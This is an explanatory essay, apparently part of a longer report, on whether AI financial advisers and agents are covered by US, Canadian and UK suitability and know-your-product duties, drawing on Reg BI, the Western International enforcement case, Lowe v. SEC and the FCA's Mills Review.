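# Should AI advisers be held to suitability and know-your-product standards?

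## What must brokers and advisers know before they recommend an investment?

Suitability standards legally require people and firms that recommend investments to have grounds to think that an investment fits the client. Before judging that fit, a broker or adviser must understand how the investment works, what it costs and how it can lose money. This is called the know-your-product duty. Most countries have both kinds of rules, largely because retail clients, who invest for personal or household purposes, can seldom check the advice.

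People now also take such recommendations from software. An online portfolio service picks funds based on a questionnaire, and a chatbot answers a user who types in her monthly income and asks how to retire early. Here, "AI adviser" means any AI system that recommends a financial product or a course of action to a person, whether or not the law calls that recommendation advice. Whether the duties written for people can and should apply to AI advisers depends first on what those duties are.

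This section begins with the American rules because they divide the duty into named parts. United States law distinguishes broker-dealers (brokers), who buy and sell securities for customers and for their own account, from investment advisers, who charge for advice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates both at the federal level. Brokers must also belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes conduct rules for its members and disciplines those who break them.

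### The three parts of suitability

FINRA's suitability rule is Rule 2111. Its current text, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, contains three obligations.

Reasonable-basis suitability concerns the product, not a particular customer. After reasonable diligence, the broker must have grounds to believe that the recommendation suits at least some investors. How much diligence is reasonable depends on how complex and risky the product is and how well the broker already knows it, but the broker must come away understanding the potential risks and rewards. Recommending a security without that understanding is itself a violation, so a broker can break the rule even if the product performs well and happens to fit the customer.

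Customer-specific suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the particular customer, given that customer's investment profile. The profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may want the money back), risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses. The factors may carry different weight in different cases, but the broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain and analyse all of them unless there are specific, documented grounds for treating one as irrelevant to this customer. A recommendation based on age and risk tolerance alone would normally fail this standard, even if it looked sensible.

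Quantitative suitability applies to a series of recommendations, which can be excessive even if each trade is defensible on its own. FINRA sets no single test for excessive trading, but factors that can indicate it include the turnover rate (how often the account's holdings are replaced), in-and-out trading, and the cost-equity ratio, which is the account's annual costs divided by its average value. If an account averages $50,000 over a year and the customer pays $10,000 in commissions and other charges, the ratio is 20 percent. The investments must then return 20 percent just to cover those costs.

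Two smaller provisions are clearly relevant to software. First, a broker cannot disclaim responsibility under the rule, so fine print saying "this is not advice" does not remove the duty. Second, the rule does not cover general education. A broker may explain diversification, compound returns or the historical gap between stocks and bonds without assessing suitability, as long as the broker does not recommend a particular security. The duties begin only with a recommendation, a term FINRA does not define but applies according to the facts and circumstances.

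### Regulation Best Interest

For retail clients, a stricter federal rule, Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), has replaced FINRA's Rule 2111. The SEC adopted Reg BI in June 2019, and brokers had to comply from June 30, 2020. Without a change to FINRA's rules, brokers would have owed retail clients both duties. FINRA reasoned in *Regulatory Notice 20-18* (2020) that a broker who met the best-interest standard would necessarily meet the suitability standard, so it amended Rule 2111 to no longer apply where Reg BI does. Rule 2111 still applies to institutions, such as pension funds, and to people who will not use the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes, such as small business owners. At the same time, to match Reg BI, FINRA extended the quantitative suitability duty to brokers who lack actual or de facto control over the account.

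Under Reg BI, a broker who recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail client must act in the client's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting its own interest first. A broker satisfies this duty by meeting four obligations set out in *§ 240.15l-1 Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code.

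The disclosure obligation requires a broker to tell the client in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, the capacity in which the broker is acting, the fees, any limits on the range of products offered, and any conflicts of interest that bear on the recommendation. The conflict of interest obligation requires a firm to have written policies to identify its conflicts and to disclose or remove them. If a conflict gives an individual broker an incentive to put his own or the firm's interest ahead of the client's, the firm must also mitigate it. The firm must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses for selling specific securities within a limited period. The compliance obligation requires the firm to have, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the regulation as a whole.

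The care obligation covers what a broker must know about the product and the client. It requires the broker to exercise "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" to do what its three clauses describe.

Clause (A) succeeds reasonable-basis suitability. The broker must understand the potential risks, rewards and costs of the recommendation, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers. The corresponding passage of Rule 2111 covers risks and rewards but not costs.

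Clause (B) requires the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the particular client's best interest, given the client's profile and the same risks, rewards and costs, and that it does not place the broker's interest ahead of the client's. This depends on clause (A), because a broker who is wrong about how a bond can fail cannot reliably judge whether it suits the client's tolerance for loss.

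Clause (C) carries over quantitative suitability. A series of transactions must not be excessive and must be in the client's best interest when taken together, even if each transaction meets the standard on its own.

All three clauses bind both the firm and the "natural person" who works for it, whereas the conflict and compliance obligations bind only the firm. The clauses also use mental verbs, requiring brokers to *understand* and to have a reasonable basis to *believe*. These verbs are much harder to apply to a language model than to a person whom an investigator can question under oath.

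### How the fiduciary duty of advisers differs

Investment advisers work under a different statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Caspi, Felber and Gillis describe its two components in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*. The duty of loyalty requires advisers to act in the client's best interest at all times, disclose all material facts and avoid conflicts of interest. The duty of care requires them to give advice that is in the client's best interest, given the client's objectives, risk tolerance and needs.

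When an investment is recommended, an adviser's fiduciary duty is close to a broker's duty under Reg BI. Caspi and colleagues suggest that any remaining difference in conduct may depend on how much advice the broker's relationship with the client involves. The duties differ more clearly in when and to whom they apply. The SEC staff's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* describes the fiduciary duty as applying to all advisory clients and to the entire advisory relationship, whereas Reg BI's best-interest obligation applies only when a broker makes a recommendation to a retail customer. Suppose a client buys a bond in March and the issuer changes its business in September. The broker's Reg BI duty applied to the March recommendation, while an investment adviser with a continuing relationship still owes the client care and loyalty in September.

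### The product duty in the United States and Canada

Canadian securities law makes knowing the product a separate duty, under section 13.2.1 of National Instrument 31-103. In Québec, the instrument appears as the Autorité des marchés financiers' *Regulation 31-103* (2026).

| Rule | What the duty covers | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| US: FINRA Rule 2111 (recommendations outside Reg BI) | Understanding the potential risks and rewards of the security or strategy | Firm and individual |
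| US: Reg BI, care obligation (retail clients) | Understanding the potential risks, rewards and costs of the recommendation | Firm and individual |
| Canada: section 13.2.1, firm's duty | Assessing structure, features, risks, initial and ongoing costs and their impact; approving the security; monitoring it for significant changes | Firm |
| Canada: section 13.2.1, individual's duty | Taking steps to understand the same features; recommending only securities that the firm has approved | Individual |

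The American rules place one duty on the firm and the broker together, while Canada gives each a separate duty. In Canada, the individual must understand a security well enough to make the suitability determination under section 13.3. That determination requires the individual to consider the client's circumstances, the account's concentration and liquidity, the effect of costs and a reasonable range of alternatives, and to put the client's interest first. A change in a security that the client already holds can also require the individual or the firm to reassess suitability.

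The Canadian Securities Administrators and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization reviewed how well 105 firms meet these requirements and reported the results in *Staff Notice 31-368*. Many firms could not produce enough documentation of their product assessments. In some cases, a central team had assessed and approved a security, but nothing showed that the individuals who then picked it from the approved list had taken steps to understand it. Other firms waited for issuers to tell them when a product changed.

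Some firms also had imprecise information about their clients, recording net financial assets in ranges as wide as $1 million to $5 million. A $400,000 purchase by a client in that range could be from 8 to 40 percent of those assets, so the firm could do little more than guess whether it would make the client's portfolio too concentrated.

The reviewers also described practices they found acceptable. For widely available funds, some firms had individuals acknowledge that they had reviewed the key facts. Certain exempt market dealers, which sell securities offered without a prospectus, required individuals to pass an examination on the firm's due diligence memo before recommending the security, and to retake it after a significant change. Unlike an acknowledgment, an examination gives at least some evidence of what someone took from the document, and in principle a machine could be examined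 the same way. The notice also covers portfolio managers that approved securities on the basis of model outputs. CSA and CIRO staff told these firms to document the model, its outputs and their continuing oversight of it.

### A case: Western International Securities and the L Bonds

In June 2022 the SEC sued Western International Securities, a California broker-dealer, and five of its brokers for breaching Reg BI. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) describes in unusual detail how they allegedly failed to understand a product they recommended.

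The product was the L Bond, a corporate bond from GWG Holdings. It paid between 5.5 and 8.5 percent a year for terms of two to seven years, with a minimum purchase of $25,000. No agency rated it, and there was no market for reselling it. GWG's original business was buying life insurance policies from people who no longer wanted them, paying the premiums, and collecting when the insured died. After transactions in 2018 and 2019 with another company, Beneficient, it stopped acquiring policies and turned to lending against hard-to-sell assets. Both companies had histories of losses. GWG's largest asset at the end of 2019 was $2.4 billion of goodwill, the amount by which the price of a business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Without that goodwill, GWG's liabilities far exceeded its assets. The 40-page prospectus warned of a "high degree of risk" and described the bonds as suitable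 only for people with substantial financial resources and no need for liquidity.

Western's brokers sold about $13.3 million of the bonds to retail clients between July 2020 and April 2021. According to the SEC, the five defendants misunderstood important facts that GWG had disclosed in the prospectus or in the filings it incorporated. One broker sold $250,000 of the bonds to a married couple believing GWG was still investing in life insurance, and learned of the Beneficient deal only months later. Another knew GWG had described the bonds as high risk in the prospectus but disregarded the warning. He assumed Beneficient was profitable and admitted he had not read its financial statements. Three of the five thought the insurance policies secured the bonds, but a senior lender had first claim on the policies, and too little remained after that claim to repay the bondholders.

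The brokers made these mistakes because they had learned about L Bonds from GWG and its sales representatives, and four of the five had trained on an earlier issue, before GWG's business changed. Western's chief compliance officer had better information, a third-party report that analyzed the risks in detail, but did not share it with the brokers, their supervisors or the rest of the compliance staff. As the SEC reads the care obligation, a firm cannot make up for a broker's lack of knowledge by holding a good report that the broker has never seen.

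As a result, the brokers failed to match the product to the client. The SEC identified seven customers for whom the brokers allegedly had no reasonable basis to recommend the bonds. One was a 79-year-old retired truck driver with an income of $35,000, who put $100,000, a third of his liquid net worth, into two-year bonds. The broker wrote that the customer wanted more interest than the 0.05 percent his savings were earning, a reason that would have justified almost any other investment equally well. Supervisors checked that the forms were complete and that the purchase did not exceed 10 percent of the customer's net worth, but nobody in the compliance department examined whether the purchase was in his best interest. When it announced the charges, the SEC (2022) described many of the buyers as people on fixed incomes with moderate risk tolerances.

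GWG missed interest and principal payments in January 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that April. Western had received about $187,000 in commissions and fees on its sales after Reg BI came into force, and the five brokers had each received between roughly $5,400 and $32,500.

The defendants contested the case for two years. A Western spokesperson told PLANADVISER that the firm believed it had complied with Reg BI, and The Texas Lawbook reported that the defendants had defeated an SEC attempt to strike out their defences of vagueness and lack of fair notice. They then settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC (2024) announced that each broker had agreed to repay the commissions with interest and pay a $12,500 penalty. On August 28, 2024, the U.S. District Court, Central District of California, issued its *Final Judgment as to Defendant Western International Securities, Inc.*,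 which imposed a permanent injunction and ordered the firm to pay $196,468.63. That sum consisted of $34,468 in profits, about $2,000 in interest and a $160,000 penalty, and equalled about 1.5 percent of the value of the bonds that Western's brokers had sold. Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether the brokers' ignorance breached clause (A), or how much a broker must know to satisfy it.

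Western was not an isolated case. FINRA's annual oversight report (2025) still listed firms that recommended offerings based solely on past experience with the issuer, or solely on what the issuer or its affiliates had told them.

### Four places where the AI can stand

Software can be involved in a recommendation in at least four ways, and the duties apply differently to each. To compare them, suppose a language model mistakenly describes GWG as a company that buys life insurance policies because its training data are out of date.

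In one arrangement, the AI condenses the prospectus or drafts an explanation, and a human adviser makes the recommendation. This is probably the most familiar case inside brokerages, since FINRA found that summarising documents and extracting information from them was the leading use of generative AI among its member firms. FINRA also says that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A broker who repeats the model's mistake about GWG is therefore in much the same position as the brokers who repeated what GWG's sales staff told them.

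A firm can instead let clients use its own AI directly. Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront have worked this way for years. Caspi and colleagues note that most of them apply fairly simple fixed rules to a client's answers, usually with a registered firm accountable for the result. A language model in the same position is harder to inspect, and the error about GWG would reach the client without first passing a broker who might catch it. There may also be no individual to carry out the individual's part of the duty, which matters most under a rule like Canada's, where the firm and the individual have separate tasks.

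A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, offered for all kinds of tasks by a company that is not authorised to give financial advice. A user may ask it about L Bonds in between unrelated requests. The assistant may know only what the user happens to mention, whereas robo-advisers collect detailed information from identified customers before they recommend anything. Caspi and colleagues, writing when GPT-4 was new, concluded that no clearly identifiable person or company could be held liable for an assistant's advice. A brokerage that gave the same wrong answer about GWG would have to answer to a regulator.

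An agent that can transact may buy an investment as well as recommend it. It may belong to a brokerage or be a general-purpose assistant with access to the user's brokerage account, so this arrangement can overlap with the others. FINRA describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules. It warns that they may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, or pursue a badly designed objective at investors' expense. Long chains of automated steps are also hard to audit. Quantitative suitability matters little for a chatbot that answers one question, but it is central for software that can trade all day. If an agent misread GWG and bought one of its bonds, the user would have no market in which to sell it.

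## Which AI systems do these duties already reach?

Suitability duties apply to whoever carries on certain activities, such as advising or broking, as a business. Suppose a 61-year-old woman has savings of 80,000, in dollars or pounds, and will need 30,000 of it next year for a new roof. She tells an AI system this and asks which fund to buy, and it recommends putting the whole sum in one stock fund. This is poor advice, because stocks can fall sharply within a year and she might have to sell at a loss to pay for the roof. Whether anyone has broken a suitability rule depends on who provided the reply, since the same reply can fall under strict rules or none.

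| Source of the reply | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser relying on an AI's suggestion | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| A regulated firm's own AI, used directly by the client | Duties apply, because the reply is a recommendation | Duties apply, in full or in the lighter form for targeted support |
| General-purpose assistant | Unsettled | No duty, on the regulator's present position |
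| Agent that also buys the fund | Duties apply if a regulated firm runs it; otherwise unsettled, with a better case for coverage than for a chatbot | The same, and the purchase may be a regulated activity of its own |

### When a regulated firm is behind the reply

The human adviser is the easy case, because an adviser who passes on the AI's choice of fund owes the woman the same duties as for any other recommendation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, likewise holds that firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

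If a brokerage's own chatbot answers a customer, the duties under Regulation Best Interest depend on whether the answer is a recommendation. Under FINRA's guidance, the test is objective. A communication is a recommendation if, given its content, context and presentation, a customer would reasonably take it as a suggestion to act, or refrain from acting, on a security or investment strategy. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to qualify. Several messages can together amount to a recommendation even if none would alone. It makes no difference whether a person or a computer program started the communication.

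That last point is older than language models. In 2001 FINRA's predecessor, NASD, published guidance for online brokers on which website tools made recommendations. Under the guidance, a search engine that let customers filter stocks and funds by their own criteria did not make recommendations. A tool that used a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance to produce a list of specific securities to buy did, as did software that mined a customer's online activity and then sent her investment suggestions.

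The woman's exchange with the chatbot clearly resembles the second tool. If the chatbot had only explained how stock funds differ from money market funds, it would have stayed within the exception for education. But conversations are harder to classify than web pages because they can shift from one purpose to another. A chatbot might explain fund types, narrow the choice to three funds when she mentions her age, and then point out the cheapest. Together, those messages may well be a recommendation, even if the chatbot never tells her to buy in any one of them.

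The SEC has also long accepted that investment advisers can deliver advice through software. Its registration rules include a category for firms that advise clients through an interactive website that applies algorithms to the personal information each client enters.

### Does a general-purpose assistant resemble a publisher?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not become brokers just because their assistants discuss funds, so Regulation Best Interest does not apply to them. Whether they are investment advisers is less clear. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, directly or through publications, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them.

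SEC staff read this definition broadly in guidance from 1987. Compensation can be any economic benefit, even if the client pays no separate fee for the advice. Giving specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions can be enough to count as being in the business of advising. A subscription assistant that names funds for users every day could meet the definition on that reading. Its developer would reply that the company sells general software, that users prompt the advice, and that nobody at the company has advised anyone. The definition also covers only advice about securities, so the Act would not apply if the woman had asked for the best savings account.

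Even a company that meets the definition is excluded from the Act if it publishes a bona fide newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

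The Court ruled for Lowe, holding that his newsletters came within the exclusion because they offered general commentary and did not tailor advice to any subscriber's portfolio or needs. They were "bona fide" because they contained disinterested analysis rather than promotion of particular stocks. They had general and regular circulation because Lowe offered them to the public on a schedule and did not time them to specific market events. Lowe did not become his subscribers' adviser just because they might follow the newsletters' advice to buy or sell. The exclusion applied as long as his communications with them stayed "entirely impersonal" and did not develop into the person-to-person relationships that Congress had meant to regulate.

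A chatbot's reply to the woman fits this description badly. It is written when she asks, draws on her age, savings and roof, and goes to no other user, so it has no circulation in the ordinary sense. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the exchange also begins to look like a continuing relationship. But when an assistant explains what an expense ratio is, or summarises the case for index funds in the same terms for anyone who asks, it does roughly what a newsletter or financial magazine does. Because the exclusion was written for publishers as a class, a court would have to decide whether one product can be a publication for some questions and an adviser for others.

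The developers' better argument is constitutional. Three justices agreed that Lowe should win but would have relied on the First Amendment. Justice White, writing for them, distinguished speech to the public from the work of a professional who personally takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client. A developer could argue that its model has no client and only generates text on request. That argument is respectable, but it gets weaker as assistants collect more information about their users. *Lowe* probably does not protect the reply about the roof money, though a court could disagree. The case also cannot settle whether the developer was in the business of advising.

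### Advice, guidance and targeted support in the UK

In the UK, it is a criminal offence to carry on a regulated activity by way of business without authorisation or an exemption. Advising on investments is one such activity. Under Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001, the advice must be given to someone as an investor or potential investor, and must concern the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Telling the woman to buy a named fund is specific enough to count, while telling her that people her age often hold some stocks is too general.

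"Guidance" is the everyday name for help on the unregulated side of this line, such as facts, explanations and lists of options. Where the line falls depends on whether the company is authorised. Since 2018, most authorised firms, such as banks, have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one that they present as suitable for the client or base on her circumstances. Companies without authorisation, such as technology companies, are still subject to an older and wider definition, under which an opinion on the merits of a particular investment can be enough, even if it ignores the recipient's circumstances.

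Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support. They can suggest a product or course of action that they have designed for a group of people with shared characteristics, without assessing each person in full. A pension provider's AI might place the woman among customers in their early sixties with large cash savings and suggest a fund suited to that group. The firm must still define the group sensibly. Here it should exclude anyone who needs much of the money within a year, and an AI that ignored what she said about the roof would put her in the wrong group. Targeted support makes regulated help cheaper to provide, but companies without FCA authorisation cannot offer it.

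### Why the FCA places general-purpose assistants outside

According to EconoTimes, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, and tools built specifically to give financial advice as likely to fall within it. The FCA therefore does not treat the reply about the roof money as regulated advice from whichever company runs the assistant, though the wording of Article 53 might suggest that it is.

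Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position that consumers who use these systems to make investment decisions are not receiving regulated advice. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, published in the trade magazine Professional Adviser, he points out that the FCA accepts that consumers use the systems this way and has itself warned that the answers may be misleading, inaccurate or out of date. He tested the position by asking several widely available models for discrete financial advice. He argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but concedes that there are "genuine legal complications".

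Of the several limits in the legislation, the most important is probably the business test. Advising on investments is covered only if a company carries on the *business* of engaging in regulated activities, which is a narrower condition than engaging in them in the course of some other business. A developer can argue that its business is general software and that questions about funds are a small part of what users type. This would explain why the FCA separates general-purpose assistants from purpose-built ones, although both may give identical answers. That argument is less persuasive for a developer that advertises its assistant for investing or adds features for managing a portfolio.

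Britain also has a publisher exclusion. Article 54 exempts advice in periodicals, and in services that provide regularly updated news or information, if the principal purpose of the whole is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people into transactions. An assistant that composes a fresh answer for each user is no more a periodical in Britain than in the United States, and calling it a news or information service is a stretch, even though investment advice is obviously not ChatGPT's principal purpose. The Order also excludes some advice that overseas companies give to British customers who approach them first.

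The most awkward question is who gives the advice, because the developer does not know that the woman exists and no employee chose the fund. But the FCA's perimeter guidance lists interactive software among the ways of giving investment advice, and an authorised firm could hardly defend its chatbot by saying that no employee had chosen the fund. If the absence of a human adviser takes an assistant outside the definition, it should also exclude a purpose-built tool, which the FCA thinks is probably inside. The FCA's distinction between the two is easier to defend on the business test than on the idea that a machine cannot advise.

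### The Mills Review

At the FCA Board's request, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive, led the regulator's most detailed examination of the issue, a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. His July report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), found the regulatory framework sound overall but its perimeter "blurred" by general-purpose tools.

The review orders AI systems on a five-level scale of autonomy, adapted from work by Feng and colleagues. Each level takes its name from the role left to the human:

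| Level | Human's role | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The AI summarises product terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | The AI compares savings products while the user refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The AI prepares an application or transfer for the user to authorise |
| 5 | Observer | The AI carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them for review |

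At the first level, Mills is mainly concerned with accuracy and how far people rely on the answers. "Advice-like influence" appears as the human becomes a collaborator and then a consultant. Towards the fifth level, the problems are consent, accountability and redress, because the person sets limits in advance instead of making each decision. The scale helps identify the risks, but it does not show which systems the law covers. The reply to the woman would be at about level 3 whether it came from her bank's app or a general-purpose assistant, but only the bank would owe her a duty.

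The UK regulates listed activities, and a general-purpose tool can influence financial decisions without clearly performing any of them. As people rely on such tools to search, compare and transact, whoever owns the tool may decide which products they see and in what order. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that Mills still considers the activity-based approach broadly sound and sees pressure mainly where general-purpose applications operate.

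Mills therefore first recommends that the FCA Board "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* summarises this as a call for the FCA to review, within three to six months, the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, including how consumers use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Six months from publication is early January 2027. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that Mills was not proposing an immediate crackdown on big technology companies. PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and advisers, welcomed the attention to the perimeter partly because it wants a level playing field for regulated firms. Its members would gain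 if their unregulated competitors had to meet the same standards.

The consumer research behind the review gives the legal question some urgency. Around 26 percent of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and Mills found limited awareness that formal routes to recourse would not apply. In the survey, which the FCA commissioned in April 2026, 5,026 users of retail financial services considered a scenario in which a general-purpose tool advised on investment options. Only 40 percent correctly identified that they would have no formal recourse, EconoTimes reports. Answers to a hypothetical case do not show what people would check before investing real money. Still, if three in five miss the lack of recourse when asked directly, few are likely to consider it when they ask a chatbot for advice.

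### The FCA's response in October 2026

The FCA had not fully answered this question when members of the House of Lords took it up. In *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, Hughes (2026) reported on September 2 that peers had challenged the regulator over whether it should regulate platforms such as ChatGPT.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the answer at a Bloomberg event on October 19. In her speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), she said that the FCA was taking six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work. She was cautious about the perimeter. Professional Adviser's account of the speech, *FCA* (2026), quotes her as saying that the answer was not simply to expand the regulator's remit but to "make the existing boundary clear". She asked the providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate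 and consistent disclaimers" whenever their systems generate financial information or advice, but set no deadline.

Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, stressed that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI despite the risks (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA cannot change the perimeter alone, because the Treasury and Parliament control the legislation that lists regulated activities, and ministers are less likely to change that list if the regulator does not ask. But if Fatchett is right, some assistants are already giving regulated advice, and a court could reach that conclusion without any change to the Order.

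The FCA also found confusion in a newer survey, conducted in July 2026, of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying them. About 80 percent of the less experienced investors had used AI to help them invest, and EconoTimes reports that 44 percent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The sample was small and limited to people already interested in investing, so the figures should not be generalized to the whole population, but they do describe the group most likely to act on a chatbot's answer.

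### What "not financial advice" achieves

A disclaimer does little for a company that already owes these duties. A US broker cannot disclaim its responsibility for suitability, and the Advisers Act voids any agreement in which a client waives the Act's protections. Wording can still matter slightly, because context affects how a reasonable customer would take a message. A note that a list of funds is only an illustration may help the list count as education. But if a reply tells a named customer to put 80,000 into a named fund, the same note is unlikely to persuade anyone that the reply is only an illustration.

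A company outside the regulatory perimeter has no suitability duty to disclaim, so its disclaimer serves as a warning to the user. Rusu wants disclaimers to warn users, and the survey results suggest that users need the warning. But the usual wording, "This is not financial advice", is a bad warning. It refers to legal categories, and a user who has just received what looks exactly like financial advice may take it for a formality. It would be more informative to tell her that no regulator has approved the service and that she could not take a complaint about the answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the free body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

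Even an excellent warning does not correct a bad recommendation. The woman would know she had no recourse, but not that the fund was wrong for the roof money. A suitability rule obliges someone to find that out before she acts. Disclaimers could raise the 40 percent figure considerably without making any answer more suitable, so a rise would be weak evidence that people were getting better recommendations.

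### Agents with access to an account

Assistants are also beginning to act on their answers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through any account a user connects. Suppose the woman connects her brokerage account to such an agent and it buys the stock fund for her.

In the United States, her broker would see an order placed through her own account. The broker has recommended nothing, so it need not consider whether the fund suits her, and any duty would have to fall on the agent's developer. The developer might be an unregistered broker if it effects transactions for others as a business, especially if it is paid for each trade. The developer also looks more like an investment adviser than before, because software that holds a client's financial details, chooses her investments and buys them is much closer to Justice White's professional,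 who takes a client's affairs personally in hand, than to a newsletter.

The change is sharper in the UK, where regulated activities include not only advice but also arranging deals in investments and managing another person's investments with discretion over what to buy. The FCA has said that users of general-purpose assistants are not receiving regulated *advice*, but this leaves open whether an agent's developer is carrying on one of the other activities. Mills's scale helps with that legal question. At level 4, the woman approves each purchase, so it is hard to argue that anyone else had discretion. At level 5, she has told the agent to keep her savings invested within certain limits, and the agent chooses what to buy. The developer could still rely on the business test, but the claim that investing is incidental to its business is less convincing once it has built and sold an agent that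 invests for people.

Neither country's rules were written with this customer in mind, and customers like her may soon be common. In the FCA's April survey, 20 percent of consumers said they would probably or definitely use an AI tool that acted autonomously within preset instructions or goals. Rusu said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and frontier AI companies on a framework for such agents, covering their identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability and how they execute transactions. EconoTimes reports no deadline for this framework either.

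## What have regulators said and done about automated recommendations?

Authorised firms owe suitability duties whether a person or a program picks the investment, and regulators told them so years before ChatGPT was released. But much of what regulators have published on AI is not law, and the consequences for a firm that ignores it may range from none to serious.

A rule such as Regulation Best Interest binds firms, and a regulator can punish a breach. Guidance explains how a regulator, or sometimes only its staff, reads the existing rules. Departing from guidance is not in itself a breach, though the firm may have to explain its reasons. Examination priorities tell firms what inspectors plan to look at in the coming year, and speeches and blog posts commit a regulator to very little. Settled enforcement cases bind only the firm that settled, and usually no judge has tested the regulator's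 reading of the law, but compliance departments study them because they show what penalties a mistake can bring.

### Robo-advice before language models

Early robo-advisers turned a client's questionnaire answers into a score, matched the score to one of a few ready-made portfolios of funds, and rebalanced the portfolio as prices moved.

In February 2017 the staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management published guidance for robo-advisers. The staff took the position that a registered robo-adviser owes its clients the same fiduciary duty as any other investment adviser. Much of the guidance concerned what firms should tell clients: that an algorithm manages the account, what market assumptions it uses, how much people oversee it, and when the firm might override it, for example in a market crash.

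The staff also looked closely at the questionnaire, because it may hold everything the firm knows about a client. Unlike a human adviser, a web form can ask a follow-up question about an odd answer only if someone has designed it to. The staff suggested that firms build in a warning for contradictory answers, or flag them for a person to follow up, as when a client writes that she cannot afford to lose any money and then selects the most aggressive portfolio. They also suggested written policies for testing the code before launch, monitoring it afterwards and supervising any outside company that wrote it.

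In November 2021, SEC examiners reported on their inspections of advisers that gave advice electronically. Nearly all of the advisers had received a deficiency letter, which lists what a firm must fix. Some based their recommendations on very few facts about the client. Others had never tested whether their platforms' advice matched clients' stated objectives and risk tolerance.

The FCA had found similar weaknesses in Britain. In 2018 it reviewed seven firms that managed portfolios online and three that gave automated advice. It reported that several of the portfolio managers had not properly assessed clients' knowledge and experience, objectives or capacity for loss. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic therefore had evidence of poor customer-specific suitability in automated services well before any of those services used a language model.

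### What the SEC punished

The SEC's best-known cases involving automated investing concern other failings. In June 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that Schwab advertised as free of advisory fees. The service held between 6 and roughly 30 percent of each portfolio in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

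Holding cash could cost a client more than an ordinary advisory fee. Suppose a $100,000 portfolio holds $10,000 in cash paying 0.5 percent, and the rest earns 6 percent. The client gives up $550 a year compared with being fully invested, while an advisory fee of 0.25 percent would have cost $250.

Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method to decide how much cash to hold in their portfolios. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, and the agency's enforcement director said that Schwab actually set the amount based on how much it wanted to make. The SEC charged Schwab under the antifraud provisions of the Advisers Act, which it uses to enforce an adviser's duty to disclose conflicts honestly. Schwab paid about $52 million in profits and interest, plus a $135 million penalty.

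The April 2023 case against Betterment involved its tool for tax-loss harvesting. Such software sells a fund that has fallen in value, so that the client can set the loss against taxable gains, and buys a similar fund to keep the money invested. Betterment had told clients that it scanned their accounts every day, but for a time it scanned them only every other day. It also failed to tell them about a programming constraint that affected some accounts, and two coding errors stopped the tool from harvesting losses for others. Together, more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. The SEC again charged misleading disclosure, as well as failures in compliance and in notifying clients of contract changes. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty for distribution to the affected clients.

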